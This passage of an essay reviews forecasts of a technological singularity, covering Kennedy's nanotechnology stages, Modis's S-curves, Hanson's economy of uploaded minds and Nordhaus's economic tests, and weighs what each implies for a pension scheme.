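| Systems of nanosystems, 2010–2015 | Tiny devices that hunt down cancer cells and stop them reproducing | Experiments, including DNA devices that attack tumours in mice |
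| Molecular nanosystems, 2015–2020 | Devices that roam the body repairing DNA; computers that read brain waves | No roaming devices; doctors treated a baby's faulty liver gene in 2025 with an editing enzyme; a small number of paralysed people control computers through brain implants |
| The Singularity, 2020 and beyond | Machines making discoveries too complex for humans; a society "incomparably different" from today's | AI systems make original discoveries in mathematics; wages, taxes and pensions still work in recognisable ways |

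The first stage arrived on time, the second came about eight years late, and most of the third and fourth is still confined to laboratory research. If each stage had sped up the next, the delays should have shrunk. AI also advanced before molecular machines were developed, so the predicted order was wrong as well as the dates. Nanotechnology would therefore have been the wrong field for officials to watch for early signs of powerful AI.

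Kennedy also made a mathematical mistake when he introduced the last stage. He wrote that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where its growth rate "becomes almost infinite". The growth rate of an exponential never changes, and Kennedy seems to have confused exponential growth with hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil, his source, had written in 2001 that growth rates would remain finite, and he repeated in 2024 that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

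The mistake is easy to make because an exponential on an ordinary chart seems to have a "knee", a bend after which it rises steeply. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) points out that the knee moves when the vertical scale changes, so a planner who waits for it is waiting for something that depends on how the chart is drawn. Take a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a chart that ends at 1,000, it reaches a tenth of the full height in the seventh year; on a chart that ends at a million, it does so in the seventeenth.

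Kennedy argued more convincingly that technology and habits would change much more slowly than science, because companies take time to turn discoveries into products, especially when they are unsure of the market, and because people and institutions resist change. Like More in 1998, he noted that firms had needed years to reorganise around computers. That delay gives a government time to respond to a laboratory discovery before it reaches most homes. As with More's argument, the delay may be shorter for machines that people do not have to install and learn to use.

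His policy advice was ordinary and did not depend on what would happen after 2020. He wanted labels on products containing nanomaterials and a requirement that companies give their safety tests to the Food and Drug Administration. He thought that raising spending on health and safety research from about $35 million a year to between $50 million and $200 million would bring large benefits if agencies allocated the money well. He also proposed giving some funding of its own to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinated the work of 25 agencies.

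Kennedy appealed to the unpredictability of the future in one argument, against environmental campaigners who wanted to halt sales of nanomaterials until someone had addressed their wider social effects. He replied that many such effects are unknowable in advance, because they depend on how a technology combines with others, and that policymakers should not imagine they can guide the future better than the market can. In *Visionary Congressional report on nanotechnology*, on the Foresight Institute's website, Christine welcomed the study and called this part "the Republican angle". Ignorance of the social effects is a reason not to make approval depend on forecasting them. But Kennedy was confident that nanotechnology would bring large net benefits, which implies more knowledge of those effects than his argument allows.

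### Fitting curves and counting milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* for an academic journal. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), he called the book one of the most serious on the subject but complained that it lacked scientific rigour. His main objection is that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve. In the simplest S-curve, the logistic, growth is proportional to both the amount already achieved and the amount remaining.

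Early on, nobody can tell a logistic curve from an exponential one. When a logistic has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by a fraction p/(1 − p) of the logistic's value. At 1 per cent of the ceiling the gap is about 1 per cent, which measurement error would hide. The gap reaches 15 per cent, which Modis considers unmistakable, only at about 13 per cent of the ceiling.

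Modis also argues that the ceiling must be fairly close. He thinks a trend cannot seriously affect society until it has covered roughly a tenth of its course, and he concludes from his examples that a trend at its supposed knee has at most about fourteen times further to grow. But the figure of a tenth is an assumption, and his formula gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If data still fit an exponential, the ceiling is at least several times higher than the current level, and might be a million times higher.

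His own forecasts show the danger. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson chip of that year had 3.1 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion, about 26 times as many. He also thought the Internet boom was over for the time being, but the share of people online worldwide roughly doubled between 2012 and 2024.

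Kurzweil generally answers such objections by saying that each S-curve belongs to a particular method, and that innovation joins the curves into a continuing exponential. He accepts that matter and energy set a final limit, but calculates that technology will not approach it this century. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves fits inside a larger one, which also levels off. Both can be right, since neither has measured where the larger curve levels off.

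Kurzweil and Modis also disagree about what the same historical data show. Modis had collected lists of turning points from the Big Bang to the Internet and grouped them into 28 milestones, which Kurzweil used as evidence of acceleration. Modis assumed that all the milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brought multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts as twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap.

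Modis acknowledges that the data are weak. One list consisted of his own guesses, another came without dates, which he supplied, and some entries came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. People also remember recent events better than distant ones, which could by itself make milestones seem to cluster near the present. When someone told Modis that Facebook deserved a place beside the Internet, he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

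An exponential curve fitted to these milestones makes each gap less than half as long as the one before. It puts the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinitely many by about 2023, because the shrinking gaps add up to a finite time, just as Solomonoff's doublings fit within four years. A logistic curve fits the past about as well and puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, found that none of the five had appeared. That is good evidence against the exponential fit, but not against Kurzweil's date of 2045, which is two decades later than the fit implies.

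In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expects the next around 2050 to 2052. His earlier work dated the Internet milestone to 1995 and the one before it to 1950. The gap between milestones therefore shrank from 45 years to 28, while his logistic forecast had predicted 38. Modis may still be right that change is about to slow, but his milestones do not show it slowing so far.

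### The missing "if"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to the way people reason from such forecasts, whatever curve the forecasts use. In *If and Then* (2007), he described arguments that begin with a possible technology and end with a demand for action now. For example, a writer might argue that if implants ever make some people far more intelligent than others, society must decide how to share them fairly. The writer starts by granting that the technology may never exist, but then drops the "if" and treats an imagined future as a present problem. Nordmann thought this wasteful because ethical attention is scarce and existing technologies need it.

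A planner can reply that improbable events sometimes deserve preparation, as with fire insurance, but insurers estimate how often houses burn down. Nordmann's objection is strongest against people who make no such estimate. It applies to the last of Kennedy's stages, which had a date but no probability. It applies much less to Kennedy's recommendations, which dealt with products already on sale.

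Kurzweil would deny that the "if" is open. He told Congress that his trends made nanotechnology inevitable, because thousands of separate projects were each advancing it for their own commercial reasons. Yet he also criticised a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy for describing future dangers as if they had struck "today's unprepared world", which is close to Nordmann's complaint. *Googling the Future* also objects on moral grounds that talk of inevitability devalues people's ability to choose which technologies they develop. A government should not treat a technology's arrival date as fixed if policy can change it.

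Brain-computer interfaces, which record brain signals and turn them into commands, give some idea of how uncertain it still is whether humans will merge with machines. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, reported in September 2025 that 12 people with severe paralysis had received its implant. They use it to move a cursor, type, play games and in some cases control a robotic arm. In a separate trial, Card and colleagues (2024) implanted electrodes in a man who had largely lost his speech to motor neurone disease. A computer turned his attempts to speak into text at about 32 words a minute, with up to 97.5 per cent of the words correct.

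These devices restore a great deal to the people who have them, but they do not add to anyone's intelligence. Even if each of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's implant followed a separate neuron, the implant would reach about one in every 100 million of the neurons in Kurzweil's estimate. It reads intended movements, while merger would require computers and the brain to exchange thoughts. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which do send signals inwards, but those signals carry sound. All of these devices still require surgery, and nobody has a robot that a patient could swallow to do the same job.

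In 2024, Kurzweil expected simple brain-computer interfaces to affect daily life within about a decade much as smartphones do now. A hundredfold increase in the number of people with Neuralink implants would bring the total to only 1,200, while billions own smartphones. A later breakthrough could change this quickly, but the present numbers do not form a trend toward humans merging with AI by 2045.

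The delay matters because Kurzweil's answer to Vinge depends on people becoming cleverer along with their machines. If AI overtakes people around 2029 and they merge with it only decades later, or never, the officials running the pension scheme will have to deal with superhuman machines while they still have ordinary human brains, and Kurzweil agreed that such people would be unable to keep up.

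## Hanson's forecast of an economy of uploaded minds

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) forecast how software copies of human minds would affect pay, wealth and politics. In this future, people stay much as they are but have to compete with the copies for work, whereas Kurzweil hoped that people would keep up with machines by merging with them. Hanson already had a model of how machines affect wages, which the debate over Vinge's singularity four years later still lacked when it ended.

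Mind uploading means copying the working structure of a particular person's brain into a computer, so that the copy thinks and acts as the person did. Researchers call the copy an emulation. Hanson called it an upload in 1994 and an "em" in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*.

### Scan, model, run

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap for the technology after a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In the first of their three steps, technicians scan a brain by preserving it chemically, cutting it into extremely thin slices and imaging each slice, probably with an electron microscope. Most people at the workshop thought the images would have to show details as small as 5 nanometres across, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. Slicing destroys the brain, so the first uploads would have to be people who had died or who were willing to give up their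 bodies.

Next, software turns the images into a model. It has to follow each neuron from slice to slice, find the synapses (where neurons pass signals to one another), and estimate each synapse's strength. Strength is hard to estimate because an electron microscope shows shapes well but reveals little of the chemistry.

Finally, a computer runs the model, updating every part from moment to moment and exchanging signals with a robot or a simulated body. Sandberg and Bostrom expected simulating the body and its surroundings to take only a small fraction of the computing power.

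Uploading a mind would not require anyone to understand how the brain produces thought. Similarly, programmers can run an old game on a new computer by imitating the old computer's chip, even if they don't know how the game was written. But this is possible only because the chip's logic does not depend on the exact path of every electric current. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and their approach assumes that brains have it too. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies can change large ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, uploading may be infeasible.

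The cost of running an uploaded mind depends on how much of the brain's detail must be simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing power to simulate a human brain at normal speed, extrapolating separately from the prices of ordinary computers and supercomputers.

| Detail in the model | Calculations a second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
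|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as simple units that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| Also the electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| Also the concentrations of chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Even the first row requires 50 times the computing power Kurzweil allowed for a brain. The worker who joins a pension scheme in 2026 is either 32 or just retiring when the computers in the second row become affordable.

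### Where brain mapping stands

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating a worm with 302 neurons first, then an insect or snail, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. To test an emulation, they suggested training a snail before scanning it, then checking whether the copy remembered the training. In 2008 they saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate straight away. Eighteen years later, nobody has produced a faithful emulation of any animal.

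Mapping has advanced the most. In September 2026 the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a map of every neuron in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, about 166,000 (*First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that mapping the worm cost about $16,500 a neuron in the 1980s, while recent work on young zebrafish cost roughly $100. At the zebrafish price, mapping 100 billion human neurons would cost $10 trillion. A summary of their findings, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, extends the trend to about $1 a neuron by 2030, which would lower the total to $100 billion. Human neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish, so their price may fall more slowly. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged in this detail is a cubic millimetre,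 less than a millionth of the whole, and they have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

A wiring map does not show how strongly neurons affect one another. Researchers record living brains to find out, but this work is much less advanced than mapping. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to detect every impulse. The most recorded at once in mice is about a million neurons, or 1 per cent of the brain, using a method too slow to distinguish single impulses. Physical limits may rule out complete recordings of larger brains. Researchers therefore hope to use small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry.

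Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main constraints to be computing power and money for scanning. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data more fundamental, so the dates in the table, which are based on computer prices, are at best the earliest possible. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. A human emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

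Publicity can make brain emulation look more advanced than it is. After the new fly map came out, enthusiasts posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." Mineault examined the available code and found that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on a single music track and made little use of what it saw.

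*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes Stanford University's plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people. Such scans cannot pick out individual neurons, so the model will not be a copy of anyone's brain in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match what a brain does, from an emulation, which does it through the same internal causes. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. That matters a great deal to a person who hopes to survive as an upload, but an employer might still hire a simulation that could do the job.

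### How copying drives down pay

Hanson thought the range of possibilities made the future hard to predict, but he made an exception for uploads because he expected their arrival to be a sharp change with clear consequences. Uploaded minds would still be human, so the economics of human workers would still apply, with only the supply of workers changed.

Hanson imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who receives an offer to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with all her skills but without her job, spouse or possessions. She might agree if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. She would not need to give it any money, because an investor could lend it the price of the computer and take repayment from its wages. The copy might then make copies of itself for the same reason.

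Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, the few who agreed could keep doing so until lawyers' pay fell to the lowest amount that any capable one of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. Investors could lend copies the money to retrain for trades in which no worker had been uploaded.

Suppose that running a copy costs $10 a day, including rent for the computer, and that a copy can earn $100. Each copy earns $90 a day more than it costs, so lenders finance more of them. As the number of copies rises, employers can offer less. Copying remains profitable until pay falls to $10, or to $12 if even the least demanding upload insists on $2 a day for pleasures.

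The number of copies this takes depends on how quickly pay falls as workers multiply. In a textbook economy where workers receive two-thirds of output and the owners of capital one-third, pay falls with the cube root of the number of workers if the amount of other capital stays fixed. Pay would drop from $100 to $10 once there were 1,000 workers for every original one. Output and the income of capital owners would both rise a hundredfold.

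Hanson argued that governments would do better to tax uploads than to ban them. In the same economy, for example, the state could charge $5 a day for each copy and divide the money equally among the original people.

| | Copying banned | Copying free | $5 daily tax on each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers for each original worker | 1 | 1,000 | about 296 |
| Daily pay | $100 | $10 | $15 |
| Daily income of a person who owns only their labour | $100 | $10 | about $1,490 |
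| Daily income of a person who also owns an average share of capital | $150 | $5,010 | about $3,710 |

With free copying, a person with an average share of capital becomes 33 times richer, while a person with none earns enough to run a computer but not to feed and house a human body. Under the tax, the economy grows somewhat less, but both people are far better off than under a ban. Other assumptions would change the size of these gains, but pay would still fall to the cost of a copy as long as copies could do the work and nothing stopped people from making them.

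Hanson advised people to diversify by putting savings into funds and property, or even by selling a share of their future wages. A pension fund that owns shares diversifies its members' savings for them. A scheme that relies on later workers' contributions could also prosper, but only if it could collect from uploads. That might be hard, since Hanson expected uploads to travel over ordinary communication lines, and a heavily taxed one could quickly leave the country.

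Hanson also made forecasts that officials could check as events unfolded. Interest rates would rise. Janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early uploads would lack good bodies. Uploads would use fewer computer tools than people do now, since cheap labour gives employers less reason to buy equipment. Readers can see from his reasoning which fact would have to be different for each forecast to fail.

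Supply and demand are much less useful for predicting how fast the economy would grow. Workers now take about two decades to raise and train, which limits growth however quickly factories can make machines. If factories could make workers too, this limit would disappear. Hanson based his estimate in *The Age of Em* on past growth. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson settled on about a month, which would mean growth of about 4,000-fold in a year.

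Two earlier jumps in growth are weak evidence for the size of a third. Hanson's 1998 guess, that the economy would double every two years, was 24 times slower. Planners can trust the predicted direction of wages more than either growth rate.

### Three conditions

Hanson's forecast depends on uploads arriving before other machines that can do most human work. In 1994 he suspected that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people would ever face. Later he asked AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, with no sign of acceleration, and Hanson inferred that covering the full distance would take two to four centuries.

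As of 2026, that estimate looks far too long. AI systems already make original discoveries in mathematics, while researchers are still trying to emulate a fly. AI has already sped up brain mapping by tracing neurons automatically, and it might do so further, but uploads would then enter a labour market full of capable machines.

If AI arrives before uploaded minds, Hanson's argument about pay holds up better than his picture of society. Cheap copying lowers wages whether the copied worker is an uploaded human or an AI, provided it can do the same jobs. Hanson himself noted that people should prepare for AI arriving first in the same way, by owning a wide range of assets. But his forecasts about which copies would agree to exist, how they would organise themselves and what they would want from politics depend on the copies having human minds. An AI system need not want a life worth living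 or worry about repaying a loan.

Hanson also assumed competition, with no authority strong enough to prevent copying. He expected voters to be hostile to "machine-people" who undercut their wages, and he took the possibility of a ban seriously. But he argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, some country would allow uploads, and a ban elsewhere would only delay them. He thought delay would make matters worse because computers would become cheaper in the meantime. Uploads would then multiply more suddenly when they arrived, and copies of the first few dozen might fill nearly every job before anyone else could compete.

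This is a reason to doubt that a ban would last, but there is less reason to expect pay to reach $10. Even a modest tax greatly changes the outcome, as the table shows, and a large country could impose one on work done for its own customers. Hanson regarded taxes as second-best and warned that especially heavy ones might provoke a revolt. He thought the best protection was to let uploads live, trade and work among everyone else. He pointed out that short people do not rise up against tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall.

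The remaining condition is that uploads keep a recognisably human psychology. Hanson expected people to understand the brain too poorly to redesign it, so he thought the first uploads would have ordinary human motives. Selection would still change their values quickly. Investors would lend to capable people who were content to work hard for low pay, and those people would make the most copies of themselves. Selection would also favour uploads who thought deleting a copy was no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Hanson believed people already differ enough for this to happen without anyone altering a brain.

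An uploaded mind might not stay sane in such a life. Hanson acknowledged that imperfect uploads might go mad, for instance if the model got the hormones that regulate emotion wrong, and current brain models still mostly leave out such chemicals. He thought even a sound upload might break down after a few hundred years of experience. He expected this to limit training but not stop the economy, because employers could go back to an earlier saved copy. The economist Bryan Caplan accepted the technology for the sake of argument but complained on Econlib (2016) that the reasoning in *The Age of Em* "simply isn't very rigorous".

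Hanson expected the upload era to end once people built human-level AI at a competitive price or learned to merge and split minds, and he found it particularly hard to see beyond that. In *The Age of Em* he thought the era might last only a year or two. If so, his forecast covers a very small part of a pension scheme's 65-year commitment, though that part would include the years when workers without capital were in most danger.

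### A thousand people with one pension record

A ministry could correctly predict pay, profits and the number of copies and still not know how to apply its own laws, because policymakers count people and write rules on the assumption that nobody can make more adults at will. Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial changes, and added that large families of copies would at least have obvious candidates to represent them.

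In the taxed economy, copies outnumber people by about 295 to one. If copies can vote, they can decide to share the tax revenue among themselves, and a rich candidate could pay to have a million supportive copies made the night before an election. If copies cannot vote, nearly all the workers in the country have no say in its laws, although many of them remember voting before they uploaded. The state could give each family of copies one vote to share, but copies in the same family might disagree after living separately for years.

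Welfare rights have the same problem. If every resident is entitled to $20 a day and a copy costs $10 a day to run, making copies is profitable even if they never work. The state would have to limit copying, restrict the payment or go bankrupt.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain why a government could not safely settle this by ignoring the copies. If digital minds can be conscious, mass production could create vast numbers of them, each needing very few resources to benefit, and together they might have a stronger moral claim to those resources than humanity does. Shulman and Bostrom think disregarding such claims could be a moral catastrophe, but honouring them naively could be a disaster for humans. They recommend reforming institutions and deciding in advance which kinds of minds to create.

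Official statistics would mislead as well. When copying is free in the example, output per worker falls from $150 a day to $15, which looks like the worst depression in history, though total output has risen a hundredfold. A census would need a rule for whether to count saved copies that are not running. Age would stop being a useful measure. Hanson calculated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall might live about 260 times faster than a person. At that speed, the 42 years between a first pension contribution and retirement would pass in 59 days.

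Suppose the worker who joined the scheme in 2026 uploads just before retiring in 2068 and makes 999 copies. All 1,000 uploads remember paying in for 42 years, and none has a better claim than the others to be the person who did. Because the scheme has only one worker's contributions, it could divide one pension among all 1,000 or pay only the upload the worker named beforehand. Either rule would keep the scheme solvent, and a parliament could adopt one long before anybody knows whether uploading will work.

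## Nordhaus's tests for an approaching economic singularity

In the upload economy described above, workers and owners of capital kept fixed fractions of national income, no matter how many copies joined the workforce. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021, circulated since September 2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked what would happen if machines could take a growing fraction. He built a model in which growth then speeds up without limit, and he listed the statistics that should change first. The paper's published introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), concludes tentatively that the singularity is not near but that the tests "can give early warning signs of its occurrence". A pension ministry could use such signs if they came early enough to act on.

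### How cheaper machines could take over the economy

Nordhaus (2017), a revised draft, begins by objecting to forecasts based on computing power alone. Computing had become millions of billions of times faster and cheaper than the quickest human calculators of the nineteenth century, but the economy also needs labour, energy and materials, and a phone's output cannot replace food. Cheaper computers transform the economy only if they can replace those inputs.

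The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computers become 10 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5 per cent more computers per worker, so their spending on computers rises by about 2.5 per cent relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only 5 per cent more, and spending on computers falls relative to wages. If the elasticity is one, spending on computers relative to wages stays the same.

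In Nordhaus's model, workers and "information capital" (computers, software and the like) together produce a single good, which people either consume or turn into more capital. Each unit of capital also becomes more effective every year. The growth rate of output is then

g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L),

where Y is output, A is the effectiveness of capital, K is its quantity, L is the number of workers and α is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners of capital. Growth is thus a weighted average of growth in effective capital and growth in labour, and the elasticity determines where the weights go. The table shows the long-run results if the number of workers stays fixed, capital becomes 10 per cent more effective each year, and its owners start with a third of income.

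| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |
| Exactly 1 | Stays at a third | Settles at 5% |
| Above 1 | Rises towards 100% | Rises without limit |

The bottom row describes the singularity. Once capital earns nearly all income, output is proportional to AK, and more output means more capital, which produces still more output. Ignoring wear and tear, output grows at the rate h + s(Y/K), where h is the yearly improvement in capital and s is the fraction of output saved. Since Y/K grows at rate h, output has the same form as Kurzweil's double exponential and never becomes infinite.

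Nordhaus therefore set a threshold, counting the singularity as having arrived when growth passes 20 per cent a year. If h is 10 per cent, half of that growth comes from the term s(Y/K), which doubles about every seven years. Growth would reach 30 per cent seven years after the threshold, 50 per cent after fourteen and 90 per cent after twenty-one.

Nordhaus also simulated the economy's whole path with a fixed number of workers, 10 per cent yearly improvement in capital and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth passes 20 per cent a year when the capital share passes 80 per cent, and it exceeds 200 per cent a year after about 70 years. If capital improves more slowly, the same thing happens much later.

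Wages rise in this simulation too, and by year 80 they are growing by 200 per cent a year. Pay collapsed in Hanson's forecast because factories could make workers as well as machines, but in Nordhaus's simulation workers stay scarce while machines multiply. A pension scheme that collects 10 per cent of wages would receive 6 per cent of national income when workers receive 60 per cent of it, but only 2 per cent when they receive 20 per cent. The scheme could still pay pensions with fixed purchasing power because the economy would be vastly larger, but its pensioners would fall far behind people who own shares.

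That result depends on all workers being equally hard to replace. Nordhaus also considers an economy in which machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers but not for skilled ones. Unskilled pay then falls at the same rate as the price of machines. If that price drops by 10 per cent a year, pay halves in under seven years. He compares these workers to the nineteenth-century "lightning calculators", who were prized for adding long columns of figures in their heads. Adding machines put them out of work around 1900. He leaves open whether AI would do this to unskilled workers or to doctors and professors.

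### Six tests, or seven

Summaries of the paper disagree about how many tests it contains, mainly because Nordhaus changed the list, but every count has two tests passing. The 2017 draft has five tests plus a check for errors in the statistics, making six. An article on the technology site Futurism counted seven, including one on the falling price of capital goods. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the 2021 article, one reader listed six tests, including capital-goods prices and wage growth but not the elasticity or the check for errors. Another reader counted seven, so the published article probably has seven.

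The table gives the six tests in the 2017 draft, all of which use American data.

| Test | What the theory predicts | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Earlier studies; non-farm business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | By decade, 1890–2014 | Fails: peaked in the 1950s, and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 |
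| Capital share of national income | Rising | 1948–2015 | Passes: would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Private business, since 1960 | Fails: falling slowly |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising | Private assets, 1960–2012 | Passes: more than 100 years to go |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speeding up, if official figures miss improvements in computers | By industry, 1987–2014 | Fails: no general acceleration |

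The two further tests in the readers' list also fail. The prices of capital goods other than computers were falling only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

Nordhaus separately tested whether consumers could cause the acceleration by shifting their spending towards goods whose prices were falling fast. In American data on 89 categories of spending since 1929, the share of budgets spent on such goods tended to fall slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even the opposite result would not have pointed to a singularity, because shifts in spending can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-growing industry.

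The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour matters most in the theory and is the hardest to estimate. Published estimates ran from about 0.7 to 1.25. For 1948–2014, Nordhaus estimates 1.08 if he assumes that technology improved capital and labour equally, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. All the progress in his singularity model comes from better capital, which is such a bias, so the lower figure is more relevant, and it counts against the model. But that figure is imprecise. A standard correction for errors that persist from year to year raises it to 0.75, which Nordhaus could not reliably distinguish from one.

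He also estimated elasticities for computing equipment alone. The elasticity for information-processing equipment as a whole was 1.57 over 1929–2015 but only 0.71 after 2000. Firms had been buying cheaper machines without spending a larger share of their capital budgets on them. The elasticity for software stayed above one, at 1.25.

Nordhaus checks for errors in the statistics to address a complaint from Silicon Valley that official figures miss most of the benefit of new technology. If computers had improved much faster than statisticians thought, industries that use them, such as airlines, would seem to get ever more output from the same inputs. Between 1987 and 2014, only the computer and electronics industry itself had unusually fast productivity growth, at 8 per cent a year.

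This check does not work for technology sold directly to consumers. In the 2017 draft, Nordhaus supposed that such goods make up about 2.5 per cent of the economy and that official figures understate their productivity growth by at most 10 points a year. He put the effect on the whole economy at 0.025 points a year, but this is an arithmetical slip, since 2.5 per cent of 10 points is 0.25 points. That is a quarter of all the productivity growth he reports for 2000–14. Even the corrected figure does not rescue the theory, because a constant error would hide some growth but not an acceleration. To hide an acceleration, the error would have to grow every year.

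Even a singularity that is "not near", as Nordhaus puts it, could affect pensions. He doubts that one is coming, but his capital-share test gives a range from 2080 to 2120. The pension of the worker who joins a scheme in 2026 runs until 2091, so its last eleven years fall inside that range.

### What the tests can miss

Nordhaus believed that a shift of nearly all income to capital would "flash warning signals", leaving people time to think about how to organise society. His model's assumptions make such a warning likely, because capital improves at the same rate every year and growth accelerates only as capital's weight in the economy increases. Hanson noted this feature in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*. He thought the paper set a good standard, but said its model was far from the only possible economic model of a singularity and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that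 fitted the data better.

A failed test may be evidence against Nordhaus's model but not against a singularity. In Good's intelligence explosion, for instance, the rate of improvement would itself rise, which Nordhaus rules out. In some newer models, by contrast, growth is held back by bottlenecks, which are tasks that stay slow however fast the rest improve.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that the elasticity test would wrongly classify as safe. In its model, machines learn from data generated by production, so more data makes capital more productive, and more capital generates more data. Either process alone gives only finite growth, even over unlimited time, but together they can make output infinite at a finite date. Machines and workers may still be poor substitutes overall at first, because some tasks need people. This limit disappears as data makes machines good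 enough to take over more of those tasks. An economist who estimated the elasticity from past data could find a value below one until just before that happens.

Nordhaus's aircraft example shows why past data might mislead. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, and cutting it from one to none makes output per pilot infinite. Almost all the automation in his data was like the first cut, with a person still in charge of the machine. He granted that there is no reason for the elasticity to stay constant.

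A broader complaint is that economic statistics cannot show the effects of a technology that hardly anyone uses yet. This applies fully to the published results. The files in the article's archive, *Data and Code for: Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), mostly date from 2014 to 2016, with some productivity data from 2019. All predate the chatbots that brought AI into ordinary offices, so the tests provide little evidence about what those systems will do.

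With up-to-date figures, how serious the complaint is depends on how quickly AI spreads. If AI does work worth 0.1 per cent of national output this year and the amount triples every year, it would add 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.6 in the second, 1.8 in the third and 5.4 in the fourth. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy would hide the first two increases, leaving a parliament little time to act before the fourth. If the amount grew by 30 per cent a year instead, AI would take almost 17 years to reach the same size, and officials would have plenty of time to notice.

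In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson, a researcher who has argued that AI could make growth many times faster, finds it plausible that we would already see signs of such a change if it were close. But he thinks their absence counts mainly against a change before 2050. That seems right for a process that needs decades of investment, but it means the absence of signs is weak evidence about most of the pension scheme's 65 years. The tests give no probability for those later years, and readers of the 2021 article inferred quite different ones. One put the chance of a singularity by 2100 somewhat below half on economic evidence alone, while another took Nordhaus to mean that it was probably no more than 10 per cent.

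### The signs since 2025

An early sign is most likely to appear in physical investment. Before machines can replace many workers, someone has to buy chips and build data centres to run them, and that spending enters the national accounts before any gain in productivity. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4 per cent of GDP. Spending on this scale raises information capital's share of all capital, which is one of the two tests already met in Nordhaus's data.

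The capital share has also risen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put workers' share of non-farm business output at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, leaving 46.2 per cent for capital. If the capital share rose from there by 0.47 points a year, the trend Nordhaus used, it would reach 80 per cent in 2097, so the record low has hardly changed Nordhaus's projected date. To reach 80 per cent before the worker retires in 2068, it would have to rise by about 0.8 points a year, less than twice the trend.

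Productivity gives a weaker signal. The Bureau's first estimate for the same quarter showed output per hour growing at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, but over the full year it rose by about 2 per cent, close to the post-war average. Quarterly figures vary too much to show an acceleration.

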